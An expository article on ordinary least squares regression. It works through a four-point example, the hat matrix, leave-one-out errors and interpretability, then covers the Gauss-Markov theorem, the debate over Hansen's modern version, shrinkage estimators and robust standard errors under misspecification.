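# Linear regression as the prototype of supervised learning, and which of its interpretability guarantees carry over to nonlinear models

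## Linear regression as the simplest supervised learner

Linear regression predicts a number from other numbers. It multiplies each input variable, or feature, by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the products to a constant. The usual method, ordinary least squares (OLS), chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over a set of past cases. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805 to fit curves to planetary data. Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809, claimed to have used it since 1795, and gave it its first probabilistic justification (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). The word "regression" comes from Francis Galton, who compared the heights of parents and their children in 1886 and found that the children of unusually tall or short parents tend to be closer to the average height than their parents are.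 In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Ding fits a line to Galton's records and gets a slope of 0.64, which means that if parents are one inch above the average, their children's predicted height is 0.64 inches above it.

Machine learning has since produced models, most notably neural networks, that predict far better on images, text and many other kinds of data, but that nobody can interpret in the same way. Linear regression still stands out because a few lines of algebra explain everything it does, including its coefficients, its errors on the training data and the exact effect of each training example on each prediction. Some of its properties come from the linear form of the model, some come from the least-squares rule, and others hold only if the data were generated in a particular way. Whether a property carries over to a nonlinear model depends largely on which of these three sources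 it has.

### The parts of a supervised learning problem

Supervised learning uses cases with known outcomes to build a prediction rule. Ding distinguishes it from two other uses of the same data: describing how the features and the outcome are associated, and estimating how the outcome would change if someone changed a feature. The latter is much harder because most statistical tools detect association, not causation.

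Bandeira and colleagues illustrate most parts of a supervised learning problem with invented records of 50 wipeouts by big-wave surfers. The features are wave height, wave period, water depth and wind speed, and the outcome is the number of seconds the surfer spent under water. The prediction rule is chosen from a class of functions, which in linear regression contains every function that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. The physics of a breaking wave is not linear, but a linear function may come close enough within the range of recorded conditions.

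A supervised learner also needs a loss, which measures how bad a given error is. OLS squares the error. This choice affects what the line estimates, because the mean of a varying quantity minimises the expected squared error, whereas the median minimises the expected absolute error. A least-squares line therefore estimates the average outcome at each value of the features, as far as a straight line can follow that average. The fitting procedure then searches the class of functions for the one with the smallest total loss on the training data. This takes many numerical steps for most models, but OLS has a formula that gives the solution directly.

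The last step is to test the prediction rule on new data. The crucial point, according to Räz (2024) in *ML interpretability*, is that a rule is judged by its accuracy on cases not used to construct it. A rule may reproduce its training cases perfectly and still fail on new ones.

The "linear" in linear regression means linear in the coefficients. An analyst can add the square of the wave height as another feature, and the result is still a linear regression with the same formulas, although its predictions now follow a curve when plotted against wave height.

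### A line through four points

Four observations are enough to show all the machinery. Let the single feature x take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the outcomes y be 1, 2, 2 and 5. The prediction rule is a line a + bx, and OLS chooses a and b to minimise

S(a, b) = Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)².

This is a quadratic function of a and b that grows without limit in every direction, provided the x values are not all the same, so it has one lowest point. There both partial derivatives equal zero. Dividing out the factor −2 leaves two conditions:

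Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ) = 0

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ) = 0.

Statisticians call these the normal equations. For the four points the outcomes add up to 10, the x values to 6, the squares of x to 14 and the products xy to 21, and the equations become

10 = 4a + 6b

21 = 6a + 14b.

Multiplying the first equation by 1.5 and subtracting it from the second gives 5b = 6, so b = 1.2 and a = 0.7. The line predicts 0.7, 1.9, 3.1 and 4.3. The residuals (observed outcome minus prediction) are 0.3, 0.1, −1.1 and 0.7, and their squares add up to 1.8.

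The OLS slope is also a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through each pair of points. The four points form six pairs, with slopes from 0 (the points at x = 1 and x = 2) to 3 (those at x = 2 and x = 3). Each pair is weighted in proportion to the squared distance between its x values. The two outermost points are three units apart, so their pair has weight 9 out of a total of 20, and its slope of 4/3 contributes half of the final 1.2. Points at the ends of the range therefore affect the slope most, an effect discussed below as leverage.

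The best line depends on whether we square the errors. Someone drawing a line by eye might well choose 1 + x, which passes exactly through the first two points and misses the others by one unit each. Its squared errors add up to 2.0, slightly worse than the 1.8 for OLS, but its absolute errors also add up to 2.0, which is better than the 2.2 for OLS. No line has a smaller total absolute error, but 1 + 4x/3 and 0.5 + 1.5x match it, so minimizing absolute error does not give a single answer here. Minimizing squared error does, for these data and for any others in which the feature varies.

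### Residuals and projection

The first normal equation requires the residuals to sum to zero, and here 0.3 + 0.1 − 1.1 + 0.7 = 0. The second requires the products of the residuals with their x values to sum to zero, and 0 + 0.1 − 2.2 + 2.1 = 0. This second condition means that the list of residuals is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the list of x values.

Geometrically, the four outcomes form a single point, (1, 2, 2, 5), in a space with one dimension per observation. The feature is another point in that space, (0, 1, 2, 3), and the constant is a third, (1, 1, 1, 1). Every line a + bx produces four predictions, which also form a point, and as a and b range over all values these points fill a flat plane through the origin. The outcomes lie off the plane because no line passes through all four data points. OLS picks the point on the plane nearest to the outcomes, an operation called projection.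 The shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, so the residuals, which form that path, are perpendicular to everything in the plane, including the feature and the constant.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of the squared outcomes, 34, then equals the sum of the squared predictions, 32.2, plus the sum of the squared residuals, 1.8. The theorem also implies that the squared error of any other line is 1.8 plus the squared distance, within the plane, between its predictions and those of OLS. For the line drawn by eye, that squared distance is 0.2, so its squared error is 2.0.

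The coefficients are coordinates within the plane, so they change with the choice of axes, but the predictions depend only on the plane itself. If an analyst measures x from its mean of 1.5 instead of from zero, the constant changes from 0.7 to 2.5, while every prediction and residual stays the same.

None of this shows whether a straight line describes the data well. Suppose the outcomes were 0, 1, 4 and 9, the exact squares of x. OLS gives the line −1 + 3x, with residuals 1, −1, −1 and 1. They sum to zero and are orthogonal to x, as they must be, but they are positive at the ends and negative in the middle because the line misses the curve. Checking that the residuals are uncorrelated with a feature already in the model therefore only checks the arithmetic of the fit.

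Ding warns against confusing orthogonal with uncorrelated. The predictions and residuals are orthogonal in any dataset, as a matter of algebra. Saying they are uncorrelated is a claim about how they would vary together across repeated draws of the outcomes, and it holds only under assumptions about the process that generated those outcomes.

### Predictions as weighted sums of outcomes

With more than one feature the same steps go through in matrix form. Let X be the table of features, with n rows for the observations and p columns for the features, one of which is a column of ones for the constant. The normal equations become X′(y − Xb) = 0, where b is now the list of all coefficients and the prime turns rows into columns. If no column is an exact linear combination of the others, the equations have one solution, b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The predictions are Xb, or

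ŷ = Hy, with H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′.

H is called the hat matrix because multiplying y by it gives ŷ, the vector of predictions. It is computed from the features alone. Each row contains the weights for one observation, and the prediction for that observation is the weighted sum of all the training outcomes. If the model includes a constant, the weights in each row add up to one.

For the four-point example, the weight of training observation i in the prediction at a feature value z is 0.25 + (z − 1.5)(xᵢ − 1.5)/5. The formula works equally well for a value of z that does not occur in the training data, such as z = 4:

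| Prediction at | Weight on y = 1 (x = 0) | Weight on y = 2 (x = 1) | Weight on y = 2 (x = 2) | Weight on y = 5 (x = 3) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| x = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| x = 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| x = 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| x = 4 (new) | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

This is a second complete description of the same model. The prediction at x = 4 can be written in terms of the features, as 0.7 + 1.2 × 4, or in terms of the training examples, as the last outcome plus half of the third minus half of the first. The second outcome has no effect on this prediction.

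Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, uses the second description to compare linear regression with attention, the operation by which transformer networks combine pieces of their input. On this account, a training observation's weight measures its similarity to the case being predicted, after a change of coordinates that makes the features uncorrelated and puts them on a common scale. In the example, one such set of coordinates places each observation at (0.5, (x − 1.5)/√5). Each weight in the table equals the result of multiplying two of these pairs entry by entry and adding the products. The identity is algebraic and holds for any dataset.

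OLS differs from ordinary reasoning by similar cases in that its weights can be negative. A nearest-neighbour rule averages the outcomes of the few most similar cases and gives dissimilar cases no weight, whereas OLS may give them a weight below zero. If the outcome at x = 0 had been 2 instead of 1, the prediction at x = 3 would have dropped from 4.3 to 4.1. The drop makes sense for a line, which tilts when one end goes up, but in reasoning by similar cases, a higher outcome in one case would not normally be a reason to predict a lower outcome in another.

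The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ of the hat matrix is the leverage of observation i, the amount by which its prediction moves when its own outcome rises by one unit. The leverages here are 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. If the last outcome were 6 instead of 5, the prediction at x = 3 would be 5.0 instead of 4.3. Leverages lie between zero and one and add up to p, which is 2 for a line with a slope and a constant, so their average is p/n. An observation's leverage grows with the distance of its features from the average of the data. Leverage does not depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can compute it before collecting them.

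### Leaving one observation out

Residuals make a model look more accurate than it is, because each observation helped determine the line it is compared with. A fairer test leaves out one observation, fits the line to the rest, and compares the prediction for that observation with its actual outcome. With OLS, this test can be done for every observation using a single fit instead of n separate ones.

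Let uᵢ be the prediction for observation i from a line fitted to all the others, and let dᵢ = yᵢ − uᵢ be the leave-one-out error. Now suppose someone replaces the actual outcome yᵢ with uᵢ and fits the line again, this time to all n observations. The result is the very line that the other observations gave. That line already had the smallest possible squared error on them, and it passes exactly through the substitute point, where it adds no error. So the new fit predicts uᵢ at observation i. But the hat matrix is still the same, since no feature has changed, and the prediction must therefore have moved from ŷᵢ by the leverage times the change in the outcome:

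uᵢ = ŷᵢ − hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − uᵢ).

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ, and writing eᵢ for the ordinary residual, gives dᵢ = eᵢ + hᵢᵢdᵢ, and so

dᵢ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

The leave-one-out error dᵢ for observation i is its residual divided by one minus its leverage. Ding derives the same formula in a longer way, using the inverse of X′X. That derivation also gives the coefficients of the line fitted without observation i, which are b − (X′X)⁻¹xᵢdᵢ, where b holds the coefficients fitted to all the data and xᵢ holds the features of observation i.

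For the last of the four points, the residual and the leverage are both 0.7, so the formula gives 0.7/(1 − 0.7) = 2.333. Refitting without that point gives the same result. The least-squares line fitted to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) is 1.167 + 0.5x, which predicts 2.667 at x = 3. The actual outcome of 5 is 2.333 higher.

| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out error | Slope without this point |
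|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.143 | 1.214 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.571 | 1.357 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.333 | 0.500 |

Removing the last point lowers the slope from 1.2 to 0.5, so more than half of the apparent effect of x depends on that one observation. The residuals alone don't show this. The third point has the largest residual, so someone looking for an outlier would probably start there, but removing it only raises the slope to 1.36.

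The average squared error is 0.45 on the training data and 2.23 when each point is left out in turn, about five times as much. The line still predicts better than a rule that ignores x and predicts the mean of the other three outcomes, which has a leave-one-out average of 4.0, but four observations are very weak evidence that the slope helps.

The formula fails when an observation has a leverage of one. For example, if three observations share the value x = 0 and a fourth lies at x = 3, the fitted line passes exactly through the fourth point, and without that point the data don't determine the slope. Otherwise, the formula is exact for any data about what OLS would have predicted without observation i. How well it forecasts errors on future cases depends on how closely those cases resemble the old ones.

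The derivation also shows that the shortcut takes little computation because the weights depend on the features and not on the outcomes. In most nonlinear models, changing one outcome also changes the weights. No exact formula of this kind then exists in general, so finding the exact effect of an observation means training the model again without it.

### What people mean by an interpretable model

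Linear regression is usually considered interpretable because its prediction is a sum in which each feature has one weight, which is the reason Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. Räz analyzes the idea more carefully and identifies four properties behind it.

A linear model is a line for one feature, a plane for two and a hyperplane for more. Each coefficient is the amount by which the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In a neural network, the effect of a single parameter on the prediction is much harder to trace. A linear model is also additive, meaning that its prediction is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature, which does not depend on the values of the others. Many nonlinear models are additive too, but only linear models respond to a small change in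 the same way everywhere.

All four describe the function that turns features into predictions, not the world. Räz explicitly distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand something else. The four data points show how much the two can differ. The fitted line rises by 1.2 for every unit of x, which is a complete and correct description of the line, but the outcomes did not rise between x = 1 and x = 2, and then rose by 3. The slope is constant because the analyst chose a linear form, and it would have been constant whatever the data looked like.

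In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) questions linear models' reputation for being interpretable. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation, and algorithmically transparent if its training algorithm is well understood, for instance because it provably arrives at a unique solution. There is little dispute that linear models are algorithmically transparent. But they are not simulatable when they have too many features, because nobody can hold thousands of coefficients in mind, and a compact neural network may then be easier to follow. They are not decomposable when their features are heavily engineered, because a coefficient explains little if the feature it applies to is obscure. Linear models often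 need such features to match the accuracy of a deep network. Lipton therefore concludes that "linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks".

Billa (2026) applies the first of these points in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of many prediction methods. The study measures the interpretability of a linear model by its number of nonzero coefficients, and that of a decision tree by its number of nodes. These counts measure size, so they can rank one linear model against another, but they cannot show whether a linear model with forty nonzero coefficients is more interpretable than a tree with forty nodes. The study does not use them for that comparison.

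Räz accepts the point about size but denies that it counts against linear models in particular, since every kind of model becomes harder to grasp as features are added. Lipton also objects that coefficients are fragile. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Räz answers that this is a problem for understanding the world with the model, not for understanding the model itself. That classification seems right, since we can see how either version of the flu model computes its predictions.

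Räz's distinction protects the claim that linear models are interpretable, but it does so by narrowing the claim to something most users did not have in mind. People usually look at a coefficient to learn about the world, such as whether a vaccine works. The distinction also fits the engineered features less well than the flu example. If nobody can say what a feature measures, it may be true that the prediction rises by 1.2 per unit of it, but the statement is still hard to make sense of, which seems to be a gap in understanding the model too. For coefficients to be read as describing the world, Sharma and colleagues require that they come out about the same on a fresh dataset from the same source and that their signs and sizes make physical sense. Correlated features can cause both conditions to fail.

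A model can also be interpretable without being linear. A small decision tree sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions and gives one prediction for each resulting group. Most people find it easy to follow, even though its predictions jump at the boundaries between groups, its features interact freely, and its behaviour in one region implies nothing about another. Räz concludes that models can be intelligible in at least two separate ways. He names four things that generally reduce intelligibility of any kind: more features, a larger model, stronger curvature in the response to a single feature, and more complicated interactions between features. Deep neural networks have all four to a high degree. Models between linear regression and deep networks keep some of the linear model's properties and lose others, so it is more informative to assess each property separately than to judge whether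 the whole model is "interpretable".

OLS has three main kinds of guarantee. Algebraic guarantees hold for any data, statistical guarantees need assumptions about how the data arose, and structural guarantees follow from the form of the model.

1. Algebraic: if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, one set of coefficients minimises the squared error on the training data, and a formula gives it.
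2. Algebraic: the residuals are orthogonal to every feature, and they sum to zero if the model has a constant.
3. Algebraic: every prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that depend on the features alone.
4. Algebraic: an observation's features, residual and leverage give the exact effect of removing it, as long as its leverage is below one.
5. Statistical: if the true relation is linear and its errors have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another, the coefficients are unbiased and have the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators.
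6. Structural: each feature has one slope, the same everywhere.
7. Structural: the contributions of the features add up to the prediction, and none of them depends on the value of another feature.

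## The Gauss-Markov theorem and what it assumes

The algebra of least squares works on any table of numbers, so it cannot show whether the fitted slope of 1.2 is close to anything true. That takes an account of how the outcomes came about. The usual account is that a true line exists and that each outcome is a point on the line plus an error:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + εᵢ.

Someone who repeated the study with the same four values of x would get new errors, new outcomes and a new fitted slope. An estimator is a rule for guessing β from the data. It is unbiased if its guesses average out to β over all such repetitions, and its variance measures how widely they scatter. The Gauss-Markov theorem states that OLS has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators if three assumptions hold:

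1. The average outcome at each x lies exactly on the line, so every error has mean zero.
2. All errors have the same variance, σ².
3. No two errors are correlated.

As before, no feature may be an exact linear combination of the others. The errors do not have to be normally distributed or even independent. The first assumption is the most demanding, and the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls it "unlikely".

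The theorem took about a century to reach this form, as Hansen recounts in *A Modern Gauss–Markov Theorem* (2022). Gauss's 1809 argument relied on normal errors. In 1823 he showed that only the means, variances and correlations of the errors matter. Andrey Markov's 1912 textbook made explicit that the estimators must be unbiased, which Gauss had taken for granted. In 1935 Alexander Aitken extended the result to errors with unequal variances or correlations, provided the analyst knows their pattern.

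### The proof and the four points

The OLS slope for the four points is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. In general the weights are wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of x. Any other linear estimator uses different weights cᵢ, which may depend on the features but not on the outcomes. The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) give a short proof that no such estimator does better than OLS.

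Over many repetitions the rival averages αΣcᵢ + βΣcᵢxᵢ. This equals β for every possible α and β only if

Σcᵢ = 0 and Σcᵢxᵢ = 1.

Its variance is σ²Σcᵢ², because the errors are uncorrelated and equally variable. Now write cᵢ = wᵢ + gᵢ. The OLS weights satisfy the same two conditions, so the differences satisfy Σgᵢ = 0 and Σgᵢxᵢ = 0. Each wᵢ is a constant plus a multiple of xᵢ, and therefore Σwᵢgᵢ = 0 too. The cross term disappears, which leaves

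Σcᵢ² = Σwᵢ² + Σgᵢ².

The rival estimator's variance equals the OLS variance plus σ²Σgᵢ², which is zero only if the rival is OLS. With several features, the same argument applies to each coefficient and to every weighted sum of coefficients. The OLS prediction at any chosen point therefore has the smallest variance among linear unbiased estimators of the average outcome at that point.

For the four points, the squared OLS weights add up to 0.20, so the slope has a variance of 0.20σ². A simple alternative is to use the slope of the line through the two end points, which is 1.333. Its weights are −1/3, 0, 0 and 1/3. This estimator is also unbiased, but its variance is 0.222σ², only 11 per cent higher, so the two middle observations add little information about the slope.

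The ranking depends on the second assumption. Suppose the errors of the middle observations have four times the variance of those at the ends. The variance of the OLS slope is then 0.26 times that of an end-point error, while the rival estimator stays at 0.222 because it ignores the middle observations. OLS is still unbiased but no longer best. Aitken's estimator, generalized least squares, in this case weights each squared error by the inverse of its variance and has a lower variance than either, at 0.216. However, an analyst has to know how the variances differ to use it.

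### The standard error of the slope

The variance of the slope depends on σ², which the analyst has to estimate from the residuals. Under the theorem's assumptions, residual i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢᵢ), where hᵢᵢ is the leverage of observation i, so the residuals vary less than the errors. The leverages add up to p, so the expected sum of squared residuals is σ²(n − p). Dividing the sum by n − p instead of n therefore gives an unbiased estimate of σ², as Ding also shows.

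Here the sum of squared residuals is 1.8 and n − p is 2, so the estimate of σ² is 0.9. The estimated variance of the slope is 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its square root, 0.424, is the standard error.

A confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error to either side of the estimate. If the errors are independent and normal, the multiple for a 95 per cent interval with n − p = 2 is 4.30, and the interval runs from −0.63 to 3.03. If the study were repeated many times, 95 per cent of the intervals built this way would contain the true slope. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. The four points are compatible with a slope of zero and also with a slope more than twice the estimate.

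The multiple of 4.30 relies on the errors being normally distributed, which the Gauss-Markov theorem does not assume. In large samples the estimated slope is approximately normal even if the errors are not, and the multiple is close to 2. With four observations, the interval depends heavily on the errors being normal, and nobody could check that from so few points.

### Why the theorem covers only linear unbiased estimators

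Without the requirement of unbiasedness, no estimator could be best for every β. For example, a rule that always estimates the slope as 1, whatever the data, has no variance and is perfect if the true slope is 1. Requiring unbiasedness for every β excludes such rules.

An estimate is "linear" here if it is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features. Fitting a line by minimising absolute errors does not have this property, because changing one outcome can change which points the line passes through. When large errors are common, methods like this can have a much smaller variance than OLS. According to Hansen, though, such gains depend on further assumptions, such as that the errors are symmetric around zero.

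If the errors are normal, OLS has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators, linear or not. Hansen argued in 2022 that this holds without normality. He considered the restriction to linear estimators unnatural and proposed that teachers drop the word "linear" and call OLS the best unbiased estimator. His critics objected that his definition of "unbiased" assumed too much.

The four points are enough to show the problem. Consider two combinations of the outcomes:

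s = y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + y₄

t = −y₁ + 3y₂ − 3y₃ + y₄.

Both s and t are zero if the outcomes lie exactly on a line, so they depend only on the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, s and t are also uncorrelated, and their product averages zero. Adding any fixed multiple of st to the OLS slope therefore gives an estimator that is still unbiased but no longer linear.

The new estimator can beat OLS. Suppose the errors are independent with variance 1 and follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, so that most are slightly negative and a few are large and positive. Subtracting 0.012st from the OLS slope lowers its variance from 0.200 to 0.171. With symmetric errors the same correction would only add noise, so an analyst has to know something about the skewness to benefit from it. Lei and Wooldridge (2023), in *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?*,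 trace this idea to Theodore Anderson, who showed in 1962 that adding quadratic terms to a linear estimator can improve on OLS. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2022), in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?*, use similar examples to argue against Hansen, including one that estimates the means of two groups with two observations each.

But the average of st is −σ₁² − 3σ₂² + 3σ₃² + σ₄², where σᵢ² is the variance of error i. This is zero when the variances are equal, but when they differ it generally isn't, and the corrected slope is then biased. Hansen's main theorem covers only estimators that are unbiased under every possible pattern of variances and correlations, so it excludes this one. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2024) prove that this requirement excludes all nonlinear estimators.

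Their proof uses artificial distributions in which only finitely many lists of outcomes can occur. When the true coefficients are zero, an unbiased estimator's estimates must average zero over these lists. By choosing lists that occur in opposite pairs, they show that reversing the sign of every outcome must reverse the sign of the estimate. They show similarly that the estimate for the sum of two lists must be the sum of their estimates. An estimator with these properties is linear if it also meets a technical condition, which every practical estimator does. Hansen's main theorem therefore covers the same estimators as Aitken's.

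In a reply to this comment, Hansen (2024) conceded that the finding "severely limits the relevance" of his main theorem. He now relies on another result he published in 2022, which covers independent errors with any variances. Nonlinear unbiased estimators exist in that setting. For example, adding y₁y₂ − y₃y₄ to the usual estimator of a mean leaves it unbiased, because both products have the same expected value under independence. This addition increases the variance, however, and Hansen proves that no unbiased estimator has lower variance than generalized least squares, which is OLS when the variances are equal.

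Pötscher and Preinerstorfer reply that independence is an extra assumption, which the classical theorem does not need. Hansen agrees that his result is not a strict improvement for that reason. The argument went on in *Comments on B. Hansen's Reply* (2024), according to which the reply only adds to the confusion. Lei and Wooldridge resolve most of it by spelling out both the errors under which an estimator has to be unbiased and the errors under which its variance counts:

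| Errors for which the estimator must be unbiased | Unbiased estimators | Is OLS the best of them when variances are equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Any variances and correlations | Linear only | Yes, if the errors are uncorrelated |
| Equal variances, no correlation | Linear, some with quadratic terms added | Not in general |
| Independent, any variances | Linear and some nonlinear | Yes, if the errors are independent |
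| Independent and normal, equal variances | Linear and many nonlinear | Yes |

The second row lists exactly the assumptions of the Gauss-Markov theorem. The theorem's statement therefore has to keep the word "linear", and dropping it requires stronger assumptions about the errors or stricter conditions on the estimators.

### Accepting bias to reduce error

An unbiased estimator can still miss by a lot. The average squared distance between an estimate and the true value is

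variance + bias²,

where the bias is the average estimate minus the true value. A small bias may be worth accepting if it lowers the variance by more than its own square.

Suppose the true slope behind the four points is 1.2 and σ² is 0.9. The OLS slope is unbiased and has a variance of 0.18, so its average squared error is also 0.18. Multiplying every OLS estimate by 0.889 gives a bias of −0.133 and a variance of 0.142, which lowers the average squared error to 0.16. This factor minimizes the error when the true slope is 1.2, and it lowers the error for any true slope between −1.75 and 1.75. Outside that range, it raises the error because the squared bias it adds is larger than the variance it removes.

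Ridge regression shrinks coefficients in this way. It minimises the squared errors plus λ times the squared slope. Here the penalty changes the slope from 6/5 to 6/(5 + λ), so setting λ to 0.625 gives the factor of 0.889 and a slope of 1.067. Vinod (2022), in *Material Facts Obscured in Hansen's Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem*, classes ridge regression as nonlinear, which is correct if the analyst chooses λ by looking at the outcomes. If λ is fixed in advance, the ridge slope is still a weighted sum of the outcomes, and it falls outside the theorem only because it is biased.

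Charles Stein found something more surprising in 1955. When one estimates at least three quantities together, a biased estimator can have a lower total error whatever the true values are. Let z₁ to zₘ be independent, unbiased estimates with normal errors and a known variance v. The estimator that Stein later published with Willard James multiplies all of them by

1 − (m − 2)v / Σzⱼ².

On average, the sum of the squared estimates exceeds the sum of the squared true values by mv. The estimates as a group therefore lie too far from zero, and the formula shrinks them toward zero. If ten true values are all zero, the expected total squared error falls from 10v to 2v. The improvement is smaller when the true values are farther from zero, but it never disappears. Although the expected total error falls, the estimate of a single unusual quantity may get worse.

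None of this contradicts Gauss-Markov, since the James-Stein estimator is neither linear nor unbiased. Vinod complains that Hansen's paper draws attention back to OLS and away from shrinkage. He also argues that practically all nonlinear estimators in use are biased, so dropping "linear" while keeping "unbiased" gains almost nothing. He infers that a nonlinear model's estimates are biased because its residuals do not add up to zero, but this does not follow. The residuals of a line fitted without a constant need not add up to zero either, and its slope is unbiased if the true line passes through the origin.

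His conclusion still holds for most nonlinear learners, but for other reasons. If b is an unbiased estimate of β, then eᵇ overestimates eᵝ on average, because the exponential curve bends upwards. A nearest-neighbour rule averages the outcomes of cases whose true means differ from that of the case being predicted. Penalties on the size of a network's parameters are designed to pull its predictions away from the data. Hansen accepts all this, and says that his theorem is not an argument against machine learning but implies that a method with a smaller variance than least squares must be biased.

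Gauss-Markov therefore gives no reason to expect OLS to predict better than a neural network. The expected squared error for a new case is σ² plus the variance and squared bias of the prediction, and the theorem compares variances only where the bias is zero. Which method predicts better depends on the true relation and the amount of data, so one has to compare their errors on new cases.

### When the true relation is not a line

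A model is misspecified when the true relation does not have the form the model assumes. There is then no true β for OLS to estimate. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assumption Lean Regression* that OLS still estimates the line with the smallest expected squared error in the population. They assume only that the observations are independent draws from that population, apart from technical conditions such as finite variances.

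The difference between an outcome and this line is the sum of noise, which is the outcome minus the true average at that x, and nonlinearity, which is the true average minus the line. Both parts are uncorrelated with every feature across the population. This follows from the definition of the line, just as the orthogonality of residuals follows from the normal equations. But the nonlinearity depends on x, so the line is too high at some values of x and too low at others, and more data will not change that.

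The best line also depends on which feature values are in the data. In the earlier example, where the outcomes were the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the line was −1 + 3x. If x takes the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 instead, the line is −19 + 9x. The outcome is x² in both cases, but the slope is three times as large in the second.

Berk and colleagues describe how this could mislead an analyst. Suppose income depends on education in the same curved way for women and men, but their levels of education differ. Straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. The analyst may conclude that education affects income differently for women and men, although only the distribution of education differs. Trials of the same education subsidy in two regions could appear to give conflicting results for the same reason.

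Similarly, the prediction at a particular x may be off by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, although these errors average to zero over future cases from the same population. Berk and colleagues therefore suggest widening or narrowing the usual prediction intervals until they contain the desired share of the training outcomes. In large samples, the adjusted intervals will contain about the same share of future outcomes, as long as the future cases come from the same population.

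### Robust standard errors

When the linear model is misspecified, the slope varies from sample to sample because of both noise in the outcomes and the chance selection of feature values. The selection of feature values changes the slope even without noise. If the outcomes are the exact squares of the feature values, a sample with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a slope of 3, while one with values 0, 1, 1 and 3 has a slope of 3.21. The usual standard error treats the features as fixed and the errors as equally variable, so it can misstate the variation from both sources.

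The robust, or sandwich, standard error uses each observation's own squared residual instead of one common estimate of σ². For a single slope, the estimated variance is

Σ wᵢ²eᵢ²,

where wᵢ is again the OLS weight and eᵢ the residual. With several features, the corresponding formula is (X′X)⁻¹(Σ eᵢ²xᵢxᵢ′)(X′X)⁻¹. It owes its nickname to the two identical outer factors.

For the four points, the sandwich formula gives a standard error of 0.254, compared with the usual 0.424. The smaller value is misleading because the two end points have a leverage of 0.7, so their residuals greatly understate their errors. A common variant replaces the residuals with the leave-one-out errors and gives 0.778. Robust standard errors are justified only in large samples, and four observations are far too few. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that the sandwich formula can be inefficient when the model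 is correct, meaning that its standard errors vary more from sample to sample than the usual ones.

Berk and colleagues also apply the method to a sample of 10,000 people arrested in one city. They predict the number of charges with a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which the logarithm of the expected count is a linear function of the features. For the coefficient on age at first charge, the usual standard error is 0.0009 and the robust one is 0.0021. The p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero, rises from 0.001 to 0.19, so an effect that looked well established could easily be chance. The bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data, gives almost the same standard error as the sandwich formula.

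Robust standard errors correct the stated uncertainty but do not change the quantity being estimated. In the education example, they would correctly show how precisely each group's slope is known, but both slopes would still depend on how much schooling each group has.

### Models without a fixed coefficient vector

*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends this approach to almost any regression. It treats a parameter as a number that can be computed for any population, for example by minimising an expected loss, whether or not the model is correct. A parameter is well-specified if it stays the same when the distribution of the features changes but the relation between features and outcome does not. The OLS slopes are well-specified exactly when the average outcome is a linear function of the features, and the slopes that minimise absolute error are well-specified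 when the median outcome is a linear function of them.

The definition leads to a practical check, in which the analyst gives extra weight to observations with low values of a feature, then to those with higher values, and sees whether the coefficient changes. Buja and colleagues did this for a regression that predicts the number of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high, and the ordinary fit gave a single coefficient that was a compromise between the two.

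Neural networks pose a further difficulty because many sets of parameters describe the same function. A network computes its prediction through intermediate quantities called hidden units, and swapping two of these units along with their connections changes the parameters but none of the predictions. Since no single set of parameters is the true one, it makes no sense to ask whether the estimated parameters are unbiased, let alone whether they are the best linear unbiased estimates.

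The bias and variance of a prediction at a given x, however, are well defined for any model, because the average outcome at x doesn't depend on the model. For OLS under the Gauss-Markov assumptions, the variance of the prediction at training point i is σ²hᵢᵢ, and these variances sum to σ²p over the training points. There is usually no such formula for a network, but researchers can estimate the variance by retraining it on new samples. The assumptions about the errors also keep their meaning, because they concern the data and not the model.

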